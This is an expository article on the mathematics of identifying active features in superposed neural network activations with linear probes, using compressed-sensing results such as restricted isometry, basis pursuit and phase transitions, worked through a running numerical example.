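# How many linear probes identify the active features in a superposed neural representation

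## What does it mean to identify active features from probe readings?

A linear probe is a fixed list of weights that turns the internal state of a neural network into one number, called a reading. Researchers use probes to find out which properties of an input the network represents, such as whether a text is in French or contains a question. They call such a property a feature, and say it is active on an input when its value is not zero. Large networks appear to represent far more features than there are numbers in any one layer, so other features also affect the reading of a probe built for one feature. Finding how many readings are needed to identify the active features is a mathematical problem. It is closely related to the central problem of compressed sensing, a field that emerged in the mid-2000s, which is to find how few measurements are enough to recover a long vector made up mostly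 of zeros.

For each token (a word or piece of a word), a layer of width d produces an activation, a vector x of d numbers. The usual working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that the activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by that feature's value. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the additive part on an image model. The sum of the model's representations of an elephant and a pink ball was close to its representation of a picture with both. Over ten such examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline in the model's representation (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88). The hypothesis predicts this contrast, though ten examples is a small sample.

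A layer could hold at most d features if their directions had to be perpendicular. In superposition, it stores more than d features along directions that overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small trained networks and gave a reason to expect it in large ones. Language models store information about people with very little public presence, who presumably turn up in fewer than one in a million tokens. Features that rare seldom occur together, so they can share space with little interference.

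### Three colours in a plane

Suppose a layer has only two numbers to represent three features, the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, each between 0 and 1. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives red the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) produces the activation (1/3, 0). A salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) produces the same activation, because its first coordinate is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and the green and blue parts cancel in the second. Equal amounts of all three colours cancel completely. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the fully active pattern therefore has the same activation as the empty one, so no decoder of any kind can tell them apart.

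The ambiguity disappears if at most two colours are active. The three directions sum to zero, so the only way to change the amounts without changing the activation is to add the same number to all three. At least one amount is zero, so adding a positive number would make all three colours active, and adding a negative number would make the zero amount negative. Neither is allowed, so only one set of amounts can produce the activation.

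That argument depends on the amounts being nonnegative. If negative values are allowed, red and green at 1 produce the same activation as blue at −1. Sources differ on this assumption. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) includes nonnegativity in its statement of the linear representation hypothesis, while *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) allows values from −1 to 1.

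The plane also shows why it matters whether one reads the features together or singly. Set red to 1, green to 0.3 and blue to 0. The activation is about (0.85, 0.26), and only one combination of two colours produces it, so reading the features together identifies green. A probe along green's own direction returns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. It also returns −0.2 when green is absent and red is 0.4, so no threshold on this probe can reliably detect green. No other single linear probe can either, because the activations that contain green fill an angle of 240 degrees, and no straight line can separate them from the rest of the plane. But if every amount is either 0 or 1, green's probe returns 1/2 or 1 when green is active and 0 or less when it is not, so a threshold at 1/4 works for every pair. Whether single probes suffice therefore depends on the values the features can take as well as on their directions.

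### The model

Write m for the number of features and put their directions side by side as the columns of a d-by-m matrix A, the dictionary. The sparse code z lists the m feature values, at most k of them nonzero. Then

x = Az + e,

where e holds whatever part of the activation the directions fail to explain. The set of positions where z is nonzero is the support, and to identify the active features is to output the support.

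A probe is a vector b that returns the reading b·x. Stack p probes as the rows of a matrix P, and the readings are

y = Px = PAz + Pe.

The readings depend on the features only through the product PA, a p × m matrix whose entries give each probe's response to each feature. A dedicated probe is used to detect a single feature, usually by applying a threshold to its reading. For a probe with vector b, the reading is the sum of z_j (b·a_j) over all features j, where a_j is the direction of feature j. The terms from features other than the one being detected are interference. Joint decoding uses all p readings to infer the full set of active features, generally with a nonlinear algorithm.

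Finding the support is a weaker goal than finding the values, but the gap is small with a known dictionary. Once the support is known, ordinary least squares gives the values, as long as the active directions are linearly independent. Deciding what counts as active is harder. When e is not zero, a feature with a tiny value is indistinguishable from an absent one, so theorems about supports need to assume a minimum size for the nonzero values. Ivanitskiy and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only the values 0 and 1. *Support Recovery in One-bit Compressed Sensing with Near-Optimal Measurements and Sublinear Time* (2025) studies both exact recovery and a relaxed version that tolerates a small fraction of missed features and false alarms.

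All the numbers here are for a hypothetical layer with m = 1,000,000 features, k = 100 of them active on a token, and width d = 4,096. This layer has about 244 features per dimension, and one feature in ten thousand is active. There are roughly 10⁴⁴² possible sets of 100 active features, so checking them one by one is infeasible.

### Three questions inside "how many probes"

People who ask how many probes they need may be asking any of three things.

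- **How wide must the activation be for the support to be determined at all?** This concerns the dictionary A alone. In the absence of error, two codes z and z′ collide when A(z − z′) = 0, and the difference of two codes with k active features has up to 2k nonzero entries. If values can take either sign, every code is safe exactly when no set of 2k or fewer feature directions is linearly dependent. Gleichman and Eldar (2010), in *Blind Compressed Sensing*, state such conditions through the "spark" of a matrix, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Where the dictionary allows collisions, adding probes repairs nothing.
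- **How many readings of the activation suffice under joint decoding?** Mathematically this is the previous question with PA in place of A, since p readings of a wide activation behave like a layer of width p. It is also where classical compressed sensing applies. Its standard answer is of order k log(m/k) readings, provided PA nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse vector (the restricted isometry property).
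- **How wide must the activation be for one dedicated probe per feature to work?** Here the number of probes is m by definition, and the width d is the unknown. Garg and colleagues call this requirement linear accessibility, and the width it takes grows nearly with the square of k if the probes must work for every set of k active features.

The last question concerns width because the width d limits how many probes can be linearly independent. With d linearly independent probes, P is an invertible square matrix and x = P⁻¹y, so the readings determine the whole activation. Any further probe is a weighted sum of the first d, so its reading can be computed from theirs. In the running example, a million dedicated probes yield 4,096 independent numbers, and the other 995,904 readings repeat the same information. The extra readings may still be convenient, since a person can threshold a dedicated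 reading without running a decoder. This argument assumes exact readings. If each reading has its own independent noise, or if only its sign is kept, extra readings do help and p can usefully exceed d.

Someone with full access to a model's internals therefore already has p = d, so the number of readings is hardly the constraint. The remaining questions are whether the dictionary permits identification and how much computation the decoder may use.

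Elhage and colleagues had cautiously brought compressed sensing into the discussion in 2022, listing it as one reason to find superposition plausible, along with the fact that high-dimensional spaces hold exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. They also observed that their toy network, one linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, has the same recovery task as compressed-sensing algorithms but uses far less computation. A width too small for those algorithms is therefore too small for the network, so lower bounds on the width they need also limit how much superposition is possible. A theorem in their appendix shows that if the toy network recovers its inputs with small error and its embedding has the restricted isometry property, d must be at least of order k log(m/k). They added that if each feature is active with a fixed probability, k grows along with m, so the number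 of features can grow only linearly with width.

"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) leaves tighter bounds as an open question. It also suggests that, given a list of all the feature directions, one could use compressed sensing to "unfold" an activation into that of a larger network without superposition. In another passage, it describes linear representations as making features "linearly accessible" to the next layer. Garg and colleagues quote that passage as an example of treating storage and single-probe access as one property. Their separation of the two is the main reason the 2022 account needs revising.

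### What it can mean for readings to mix features

"The readings are mixtures of features" has at least three meanings, and the mathematics differs a good deal between them. In the earlier colour example, the probe (1, 0) returns 1 on a pure red token and −1/2 on a pure green one.

In the ordinary case, a single activation contains both red and green, and the probe returns 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. This reading is a weighted sum of the feature amounts. The weights, 1 for red and −1/2 for green, are known from the feature directions, and the task is to solve for the amounts. Standard compressed sensing deals with this case, however many features contribute to each reading.

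If the feature directions are unknown, each reading is still a weighted sum, but the weights are unknown too. Gleichman and Eldar studied this problem for known probes and a dictionary that is a basis (so m = d). They prove that fewer than d readings cannot determine x unless the basis is restricted in advance. Sparsity doesn't narrow down a single vector, because every vector is sparse in some basis that includes it. The ambiguity remains even with many vectors that share one unknown basis. With fewer than d readings, there are directions to which no probe responds, and flipping the sign of each basis vector's component in those directions gives a different basis and different activations but identical readings. With all d readings, x is known, and the remaining task is to learn the directions from many activations, which is what people use sparse autoencoders for.

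In the third case, the readings come from different activations and nobody recorded which came from which. For example, a log might pool probe readings from a red token and a green token without their token positions. It contains some 1s and some −1/2s, but never their sum, 1/2. Gandikota, Mazumdar and Pal (2021) define the problem formally in *Support Recovery of Sparse Signals from a Mixture of Linear Measurements*. There are ℓ unknown sparse vectors, and each query draws one uniformly at random and returns a reading of it, either as a noisy number or as a sign that may be flipped. The goal is to recover the supports of all ℓ vectors. This is difficult because the readings must be grouped by vector, which the known-weights problem never requires. *Mixture* is the technical name for this case alone, and theorems about mixtures don't directly apply to a single activation in superposition.

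In a related problem, there is still one activation, but we don't know which probe gave which reading. *Unlabeled Sensing with Random Linear Measurements* (2015) shows that, without noise and with randomly drawn probes, twice as many readings as unknowns are enough to recover any vector. For the running example, 8,192 readings would be enough, compared with 4,096 when we know which probe gave each reading.

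### Guarantees for every input and guarantees for most

Two theorems about the same probes can give very different counts because they guarantee different things. Under a uniform guarantee, one fixed set of probes works for every possible set of k active features. Under a per-input guarantee, recovery succeeds with high probability for a given set, or for a randomly chosen one. Ayaz and Rauhut (2010) explain in *Nonuniform Sparse Recovery with Subgaussian Matrices* that, under the weaker guarantee, the rare draws of the measurement matrix that fail may differ between inputs, so there may not be a single matrix that works for all of them. Papers on one-bit readings call the two guarantees "for-all" and "for-each", respectively.

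How many more readings the stronger guarantee needs depends on the decoder. A rough estimate for joint decoding with random probes adds up the failure chances over all 10⁴⁴² supports, so the chance of failure for a single support has to be below about 10⁻⁴⁴², or e⁻¹⁰¹⁸. The exponent, 1,018, is close to k ln(m/k) + k. The chance of failure falls exponentially in the number of readings p, so p has to be some multiple of that exponent, which is of order k log(m/k). The per-input guarantee already needs nearly that many readings, so covering every support adds little beyond a constant factor.

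The calculation is different for dedicated probes. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that, for one fixed support and random directions, interference exceeds a tolerance ε with probability at most 2m·exp(−dε²/2k). Because k is in the denominator, d has to be of order k log m for one support, and pushing the exponent past 1,018 multiplies that by roughly another k. A lower bound by Garg and colleagues shows that this extra factor is nearly unavoidable for k up to order log m. *Support Recovery in Universal One-bit Compressed Sensing* (2021) reports a similar result for sign measurements, where requiring one set of measurements to work for all signals raises the count by about a factor of k.

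Per-input guarantees come in two forms. Vompa fixes the active features and draws the directions at random. The other form fixes the dictionary and draws the active features, which is more relevant to a trained network because its directions are already set. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a guarantee of this second form and a worst-case guarantee, both for dedicated readings with thresholds and values of 0 or 1. With well-spread directions, recovery works for almost all supports of size up to order d/log m, and for every support of size up to order √d. At d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, these limits are about 300 and 64, as orders of magnitude only. The example's k = 100 falls between them, so this layer could be considered comfortable under the first theorem but overloaded under the second.

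The random-support result assumes that features activate independently of each other, but in language they do not. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that the supports of many natural signals are not uniformly distributed, and gives this as a reason to keep caring about guarantees that hold for all sparse signals. Vompa's example is "Christmas" and "December", which occur together so often that a network can give them similar directions and even benefit from the overlap. The overlap does not help with "Christmas in July". A per-input guarantee can hold on average over typical text and still fail on phrases like this.

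## How few readings are enough when the feature directions are known?

In the simplest case, the dictionary is known and the readings are real numbers without rounding or noise. Someone picks p probes, receives p readings, and may run any algorithm on all of them at once. The readings are y = Mz, where M = PA and column j of M lists every probe's response to feature j.

### Two readings per active feature

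The condition for the dictionary A to map different codes to different representations also applies to M. The readings determine every code with at most k active features if every set of 2k columns of M is linearly independent, meaning that the spark of M is greater than 2k. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* gives this as its first proposition.

Fewer than 2k readings cannot work for every code if values may take either sign. In fewer than 2k dimensions, any 2k columns satisfy some linear relation. Moving half of its terms to the other side of the equals sign yields two codes with at most k active features each and identical readings. (Two readings were enough for two active colours in the earlier example only because the amounts were nonnegative.)

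Random probes are enough to reach the minimum. If every set of 2k columns of A is linearly independent and P has random Gaussian entries, then every set of 2k columns of PA is also linearly independent with probability one as soon as p ≥ 2k. *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* (Donoho and Tanner, 2005) gives nearly the same figure, 2k + 1, for random measurements. In the running example, 200 readings determine which 100 of the million features are active. Recovering almost every code, rather than every code, needs only k + 1 = 101 readings, because the readings from a code with generic values on one support almost never fit another support.

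Finding the code is hard. The direct method takes each set of k columns and checks whether some combination of them reproduces the readings. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals and Images* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) describes this as a classical problem of combinatorial search. With 10⁴⁴² sets to try, a machine that tested a billion billion per second would need about 10⁴²⁴ seconds. *Compressed Sensing and Redundant Dictionaries* (Rauhut, Schnass and Vandergheynst, 2008) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time.

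Practical decoders also need columns that are far from linearly dependent. Two columns a millionth of a degree apart are independent, but swapping one for the other in a code barely changes the readings, and ordinary computer rounding can hide the difference.

### Restricted isometry

Restricted isometry puts a number on that margin. Candès, Eldar and colleagues (2010), in *Compressed Sensing with Coherent and Redundant Dictionaries*, define the constant δₛ of a matrix M as the smallest number for which

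(1 − δₛ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Mz‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖z‖²

holds for every z with at most s nonzero entries. Here ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A small δₛ means that any s columns behave almost like perpendicular unit vectors.

In the three-colour example, the code with red and green both at 1 has a squared length of 2, and its activation has a squared length of 1. With red at 1 and green at −1, the code's squared length is still 2, but the activation's is 3. The ratios of activation to code are therefore 1/2 and 3/2, so δ₂ = 1/2. With all three colours at 1, the activation is zero, so δ₃ = 1, which makes the property useless for codes with three active features.

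If δ₂ₖ is below 1, the difference between any two codes with k active features keeps at least a fraction 1 − δ₂ₖ of its squared length, so the readings separate all such codes by at least a known distance. The property is especially useful because, when δ₂ₖ is somewhat smaller, a fast algorithm can also find the code.

### Basis pursuit

Basis pursuit picks the code with the smallest sum of absolute values, |z₁| + … + |z_m|, among all codes that reproduce the readings. It uses this sum instead of the number of nonzero entries because that number is hard to minimise, while standard linear programming can minimise the sum.

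The sparsest code often has the smallest sum of absolute values. To see why, let z be the true code and let h be any nonzero change that leaves every reading the same, so Mh = 0. Going from z to z + h lowers the sum over the support of z by at most the total of |h_j| there. Outside the support, z is zero, so the sum rises by the full total of |h_j| there. The true code therefore has the smallest sum if, for every such h, more than half the total of |h_j| lies outside the support.

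For the three colours, these changes are the multiples of (1, 1, 1). With one active colour, two thirds of the weight lies outside the support, and basis pursuit always succeeds. With two active colours, one third lies outside, and basis pursuit can fail. For example, the absolute values of red at 1 and green at 0.3 sum to 1.3. If negative values are allowed, basis pursuit instead returns red at 0.7 and blue at −0.3, which give the same activation but have absolute values that sum to 1.

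Restricted isometry with small enough constants rules out any change h that has most of its weight on k positions. M would nearly preserve the length of that part, and the output from the many smaller entries would have to cancel it exactly. But M also limits the length of the output that those smaller entries can produce, taken k at a time, so their total output is too short to cancel it.

In the field's central theorem, Candès and colleagues showed that basis pursuit exactly recovers every code with k active features if δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, a limit that later work relaxed to 0.4652. A matrix with independent Gaussian entries meets this condition with very high probability once p is of order k log(m/k), and a single draw then works for every such code. The guarantee also extends to codes that are only nearly sparse. If a token has k strong features and a tail of weak ones, the error in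 the recovered code is at most proportional to the sum of the tail divided by √k.

### Orthogonal matching pursuit on five features

Solving a linear program with a million unknowns for every token is slow. Orthogonal matching pursuit is a faster decoder that builds the support one feature at a time. It keeps a residual, which is the readings minus the fitted contribution of the features chosen so far. At each step it adds the feature whose column has the largest inner product with the residual in absolute value, then refits the values of all chosen features by least squares.

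In an example with four readings of five features, the first four columns of M are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and the fifth is ½(−1, 1, 1, 1). Any four of these columns are linearly independent, so the readings determine every code with two active features. If feature 5 has the value 4 and feature 1 has the value 1, the readings are (−2, 2, 2, 2) + (1, 0, 0, 0) = (−1, 2, 2, 2).

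1. The inner products of the readings with the five columns are −1, 2, 2, 2 and 3.5. Feature 5 has the largest and joins the support.
2. The best fit with feature 5 alone gives it the value 3.5. Subtracting 3.5 times its column leaves the residual (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).
3. The inner products with the residual are 0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Feature 1 joins the support.
4. A least-squares fit on features 1 and 5 gives the values 1 and 4. The residual is zero and the algorithm stops.

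In the first step, feature 1 is active but has an inner product of −1, while features 2, 3 and 4 are absent and have inner products of 2. A decoder that kept the two largest inner products would report one of the absent features. Feature 1 becomes visible in the inner products only after the algorithm subtracts feature 5.

A wrong choice is permanent, because the algorithm never removes a feature. If features 2 and 3 both have the value 1, the readings are (0, 1, 1, 0), and the inner products of features 2, 3 and 5 are all 1. If the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of feature 5, its answer will include an absent feature. Basis pursuit gets this case right.

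Matching pursuit has weaker guarantees than basis pursuit. Rauhut and colleagues report that it succeeds with high probability on a given code once p exceeds a constant times k log m, but that no single matrix of that size works for all codes. The difference looks smaller in their experiments, which used vectors of 256 numbers built from a dictionary of 512 directions, with between 64 and 224 random readings and 100 random codes per setting. Basis pursuit did only slightly better than matching pursuit and took much more computation. Keeping the largest inner products in one pass did worst.

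### Random probes on a given dictionary

Much of this theory lets the designer choose the whole matrix M. For example, Garg and colleagues restate the basis pursuit theorem for language models as an existence result: for a width d of order k log(m/k), there is some dictionary from which basis pursuit recovers every code. But someone who probes a trained network can choose only P, because training has already fixed A.

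Rauhut and colleagues prove the theorem that fits this situation. Let P have independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/p, and choose any δ between 0 and 1. If p is at least a constant times δ⁻² s log(m/s), then with high probability

δₛ(PA) ≤ δₛ(A) + δ(1 + δₛ(A)).

If the dictionary has δₛ(A) = 0.1 and we choose δ = 0.2, the combined matrix has a restricted isometry constant of at most 0.32. Random probes therefore preserve the dictionary's restricted isometry with a modest loss. Applying the theorem with s = 2k gives the condition for basis pursuit, and the number of probes is still of order k log(m/k).

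The proof has three steps.

For a single fixed code z, the activation Az is a fixed vector, and random Gaussian probes nearly preserve its length. The probability that the relative error exceeds a given threshold falls exponentially in the number of probes, p.

The unit-length codes on a fixed support of size s form a sphere, and a finite net of at most (1 + 12/δ)ˢ points comes within δ/6 of every point on it. If P preserves the lengths of the activations produced by the codes in the net, it nearly preserves the lengths of those produced by all other codes on the sphere. This is because each of these codes differs from a net point by a short vector, and the same bound on stretching applies to that difference.

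**All supports.** Add up the chances of failure over every net point and every support. There are at most (em/s)ˢ supports, so the total is at most

2 · (em/s)ˢ · (1 + 12/δ)ˢ · exp(−c′δ²p)

for a constant c′. The theorem follows once p is large enough for the last factor to beat the first two. As in the earlier rough estimate, that makes p of order s log(m/s). In the running example with s = k = 100 and the value of δ that Rauhut and colleagues use later, about 0.25, the nets add about 387 to the exponent of 1,018 that comes from the supports.

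The first step does not depend on which dictionary produced Az, so one can draw the probes without knowing A and needs A only for decoding.

The condition on A matters, however, because no probes can separate two codes that produce the same activation. Candès and colleagues give the extreme case of two identical columns. Even reading all d coordinates would not show whether an activation along that shared direction came from the first feature, the second, or a blend of the two. Klindt and colleagues use compressed sensing to argue that sparse coding can recover features from superposition, and their argument depends on the same condition. Whether trained dictionaries satisfy it is an empirical question.

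Another line of work avoids the condition by aiming to recover the activation x rather than identify the active features. Candès and colleagues show that order k log(m/k) random readings can recover x accurately, even when the dictionary has identical columns. Their result requires the inner products of x with the dictionary's columns, sorted by size, to fall off quickly. For convenience, they also assume that the dictionary is a tight frame, a set of directions that covers the space evenly. Recovering x is the goal in medical imaging, where x is the picture, but it is little help in finding active features, since one can't tell from x alone which of two identical columns produced it.

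The probes also do not have to be Gaussian. The most natural alternative is to read p individual neurons, or coordinates of x, picked at random. *Compressive Sensing with Redundant Dictionaries and Structured Measurements* (Krahmer, Needell and Ward, 2015) analyses probes picked at random from a fixed set of perpendicular directions, again with recovery of x as the goal. The number of probes needed grows with the square of the largest overlap between a probe and a feature direction. Reading random neurons therefore works well if each feature spreads its weight over many neurons. A feature that sits on one neuron is missed unless that neuron is sampled, while a Gaussian probe responds to every feature.

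### The limits of a coherence check

To use the theorem, one needs to know δₛ(A). Computing it directly means examining every set of s columns, which is another exhaustive search. Coherence is much easier, because it involves only pairs. If μ is the coherence of A, then

δₛ(A) ≤ (s − 1)μ,

since each column can overlap with s − 1 others by at most μ each. Codes with k active features are then certainly distinguishable if (2k − 1)μ < 1.

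This check runs out early. A large set of directions cannot avoid overlapping, and the Welch bound says by how much:

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

When m is much larger than d, the right-hand side is close to 1/√d, so a coherence check can certify k only up to about √d/2, even for the best possible dictionary. In the running example, the bound is 0.0156, and the check certifies k up to 32 for a perfectly spread dictionary. Random directions have a coherence of about 0.11, which lowers the limit to about 5.

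The check is this pessimistic because it assumes that all the overlaps in a set of columns are as large as possible and add up without cancelling. At k = 100, even a perfectly spread dictionary gets the bound δ₁₀₀ ≤ 99 × 0.0156 ≈ 1.54, which is useless. In a random dictionary of width 4,096, a typical set of 100 columns distorts squared lengths by only about 0.34, because overlaps of opposite sign largely cancel. Rauhut and colleagues argue that the √d restriction is mild because compressed sensing is useful only when k is small compared with d. That seems fair for their applications, but the restriction excludes the running example, even though k there is only a fortieth of d.

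### Counting readings in the running example

When m = 1,000,000 and k = 100, k ln(m/k) is about 921. This gives only the order of magnitude of the number of readings, because the theorems multiply it by a constant, and the constants from the proofs are very large.

For Gaussian probes and a target of δₖ(PA) ≤ 1/3, assuming δₖ(A) ≤ 1/16, Rauhut and colleagues get a constant of about 356. Their condition then gives roughly 330,000 readings, eighty times the width of the layer. The version of basis pursuit they use needs restricted isometry for sets of 4k columns, which raises the figure to about 1.1 million. Both figures are too low, because the proof drops a factor of 2 from the probability bound and a factor of s from the size of the net before reaching the printed condition. Restoring both factors raises the 330,000 to about a million.

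The assumption δₖ(A) ≤ 1/16 also fails here. A million unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions have an average squared overlap of at least about 1/4,096, so δ₁₀₀(A) is at least 0.155 for any dictionary of this size. The rigorous count is therefore useless as well as inapplicable, and it reflects the proof technique rather than the number of probes needed. Rauhut and colleagues say that their constants are probably not optimal.

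Better constants exist for the simpler case where M itself has independent Gaussian entries. Donoho and Tanner quote a bound by Mark Rudelson and Roman Vershynin with a leading constant of 11.66, which gives about 12,500 readings, still three times d.

Donoho and Tanner's approach does not use restricted isometry, and it locates the threshold exactly in the limit of large problems. It starts from the set of codes whose absolute values sum to at most 1. In two dimensions this set is a diamond with its corners on the axes. In m dimensions it is a polytope with 2m corners, called the cross-polytope. A code with k active features, scaled so that its absolute values sum to 1, lies on a face with k corners, and the signs of its values determine which face.

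The matrix M projects this polytope from m dimensions down to p. Some faces stay on the outside of the projected shape, and others end up in its interior. Basis pursuit recovers a code if and only if its face stays on the outside. If the face ends up inside, some other code gives the same readings with a smaller sum. Finding how many readings are enough therefore means counting the faces that stay on the outside, and geometers already had an exact formula for that count.

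When m is much larger than p, the answer is remarkably simple. Nearly all faces with k corners survive if p is slightly above

p = 2k ln(m/p),

and below it a substantial share of them do not. The change is abrupt, hence the name phase transition. *Universality in polytope phase transitions and message passing algorithms* (2012) states the same two-sided result in terms of decoding: on one side of the threshold basis pursuit succeeds with high probability, and on the other it fails with high probability.

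Since p appears on both sides, one solves the equation by repeated substitution. Starting from p = 1,000 gives 200 ln(1,000) ≈ 1,382, then 1,317, and the values settle at about 1,325. This guarantee applies per input and covers nearly all supports and sign patterns. Preserving every face at once requires p = 2e·k·ln(m/(p√π)), which gives about 2,870. The true threshold for all faces is somewhat higher because this second formula converges slowly.

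Both rules apply in the limit as m and k grow without bound. Donoho and Tanner (2008), in *Exponential Bounds Implying Construction of Compressed Sensing Matrices*, derive conditions for specific sizes, partly by numerical evaluation rather than proof. For the running example, their simplest condition guarantees that about 2,320 readings recover all but one code in a thousand, on average over random matrices.

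| Guarantee for m = 1,000,000 and k = 100 | Readings |
|---|---|
| The readings determine every code; finding it may take exhaustive search | 200 |
| Basis pursuit recovers nearly every code, large-size limit (Donoho and Tanner) | 1,325 |
| Basis pursuit recovers 99.9% of codes, explicit bound (Donoho and Tanner) | 2,320 |
| Basis pursuit recovers every code, large-size limit (Donoho and Tanner) | 2,870 |
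| Basis pursuit recovers every code, Rudelson and Vershynin's bound | 12,500 |
| PA has restricted isometry for sets of k columns, condition as printed (Rauhut and colleagues) | 330,000 |

The figure I would plan around is 1,325, or in impersonal terms, about a third of the layer's width.

The rule assumes that the entries of M are independent Gaussians. With Gaussian probes and a fixed dictionary, the entries in each row of PA are correlated, as Candès and colleagues point out, so the Gaussian result doesn't strictly apply. It does apply if the feature directions are random Gaussian vectors and the probes are perpendicular unit vectors. There is good evidence that the threshold also holds for other kinds of matrix. *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (2009) reports millions of random trials in which several of them, some with strongly dependent entries,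 had the same phase transitions as Gaussian matrices. The rule is therefore a reasonable but unproven prediction for a trained dictionary.

The gap between 200 and 1,325 readings is due to the decoder. In that range the readings determine the code, but basis pursuit usually returns a different one with a smaller sum.

The same formulas also give the number of active features a layer can support when one reads all 4,096 coordinates. For a random dictionary of a million features, basis pursuit should recover nearly every set of up to about 370 active features, and every set of up to about 150. For the same dictionary, the coherence check certified recovery only for sets of up to about 5.

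### Nonnegative feature values

If feature values cannot be negative, the decoder can minimise their sum while requiring each value to be zero or more. In the colour example, this requirement rules out the false answer of red at 0.7 and blue at −0.3, and the decoder correctly returns red at 1 and green at 0.3.

When feature values are nonnegative, a simplex replaces the cross-polytope, with one corner per feature instead of two. The simplex has fewer faces, so a larger share of them stay on the outside of the projected shape. Nonnegativity helps a lot when there are many readings. With half as many readings as features, Donoho and Tanner find that the decoder recovers typical nonnegative codes with up to 0.558 active features per reading, compared with 0.385 when values can take either sign. The limits for recovering every code are 0.134 and 0.089.

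The advantage of nonnegative values shrinks as the number of features per reading grows. At m = 1,000,000, Donoho and Tanner list a guarantee for 4,472 active features from 30,510 readings with nonnegative values, and for 3,860 from 31,323 readings without that restriction, both with a failure rate of one in a thousand. The running example uses fewer readings, and there the rule for typical codes is the same in both cases to leading order, so p stays at about 1,325. For nonnegative values, the rule for every code has an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm, which lowers the number of readings needed from about 2,870 to 2,560.

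## How does noise change the number of readings needed?

The counts so far assume exact readings, which can carry unlimited information. *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression* (Reeves, Xu and Zadik, 2019) gives an extreme case in which every active feature has the value 1. One noiseless reading from a Gaussian probe then identifies all the active features, because no two sets of features produce the same sum. But singling out one of 10⁴⁴² possible sets takes nearly 1,500 binary digits, so the reading would need at least that many, and noise limits how many of its digits are reliable.

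The standard model adds independent Gaussian noise w, with standard deviation σ, to each reading:

y = Mz + w.

Doubling the length of every probe doubles the signal but leaves the noise w unchanged. Gandikota and colleagues point out that long enough probes would make the noise negligible, so a count of readings means little unless the signal-to-noise ratio is fixed. The convention here is to scale the probes so that the entries of M have variance 1.

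### Small errors and wrong supports

Suppose 99 features have the value 1 and one has the value 0.05. A decoder that misses only the weak feature and gets everything else right makes an error of 0.05 in a code of length 9.95, or about half a percent. The estimate is very accurate, but its support is wrong. Wainwright (2007), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, notes that, in general, a small squared error does not guarantee the exact support.

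The two goals also require different numbers of readings. Reeves and Gastpar (2010), in *The Sampling Rate-Distortion Tradeoff for Sparsity Pattern Recovery in Compressed Sensing*, note that order k log(m/k) readings are enough to keep the squared error in proportion to the noise. Exact recovery at a fixed noise level takes order k log m readings, and that many is enough only if the active values stay above some minimum. The ratio r = z_min/σ, where z_min is the smallest absolute value among the active features, compares the weakest feature's typical contribution to one reading with the typical noise in that reading.

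### A lower bound for every decoder

Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran (2008), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery*, derive a minimum number of readings for any decoder, however slow. They do this by showing that even a decoder given extra information still needs many readings.

In one version, the decoder knows that every active value equals z_min and has to find only the positions. If there are N possible supports, naming one takes ln N units of information, about 1,018 in the running example. Each reading is a signal of variance k·z_min² plus noise of variance σ², and such a reading can carry at most ½ ln(1 + kr²) units. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns a shortage of information into errors: the decoder fails with probability at least 1 − (I + 1)/ln N, where I is the total information in the readings. Reliable recovery therefore needs

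p > (ln N − 1) / (½ ln(1 + kr²)).

In the other version, the decoder knows everything except the position of the weakest feature. It subtracts the other 99 contributions and looks for one feature among the remaining m − k + 1 candidates, which requires

p > (ln(m − k + 1) − 1) / (½ ln(1 + r²)).

Both conditions must hold. (Each formula omits a factor that is almost exactly 1 here.) The bounds use z_min instead of the total power because strengthening the other 99 features increases the total signal without making the weakest one easier to find.

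Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, analyse the errors of exhaustive search directly and get a bound that is tighter for weak features. In the present scaling, exact recovery fails in the large-size limit if p is below

2 ln(m − k)/r² + k − 1.

The first term comes from noise in the estimates of feature values. An estimate of one feature's value from p readings has an error of about σ/√p. Among m = one million inactive features, the largest such error is about √(2 ln m), or 5.3, times that size. The weakest active feature stands out only if its value, z_min, exceeds this largest error, which requires p > 2 ln m/r².

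| r, weakest feature relative to noise | All positions unknown (Wang and colleagues) | One position unknown (Wang and colleagues) | Exhaustive search fails below (Fletcher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 221 | 6 | 99 |
| 1 | 441 | 37 | 127 |
| 0.1 | 2,930 | 2,580 | 2,860 |
| 0.01 | 204,000 | 256,000 | 276,000 |

When features are strong, the number of readings needed depends only logarithmically on the noise. Below about r = 0.1, making the weakest feature ten times weaker multiplies that number by nearly a hundred. These are minimum counts, but the number of readings that suffices grows at roughly the same rate. *Sharp Sufficient Conditions on Exact Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (2009) gives sufficient conditions that match the bounds of Wang and colleagues for several ways of scaling k and z_min.

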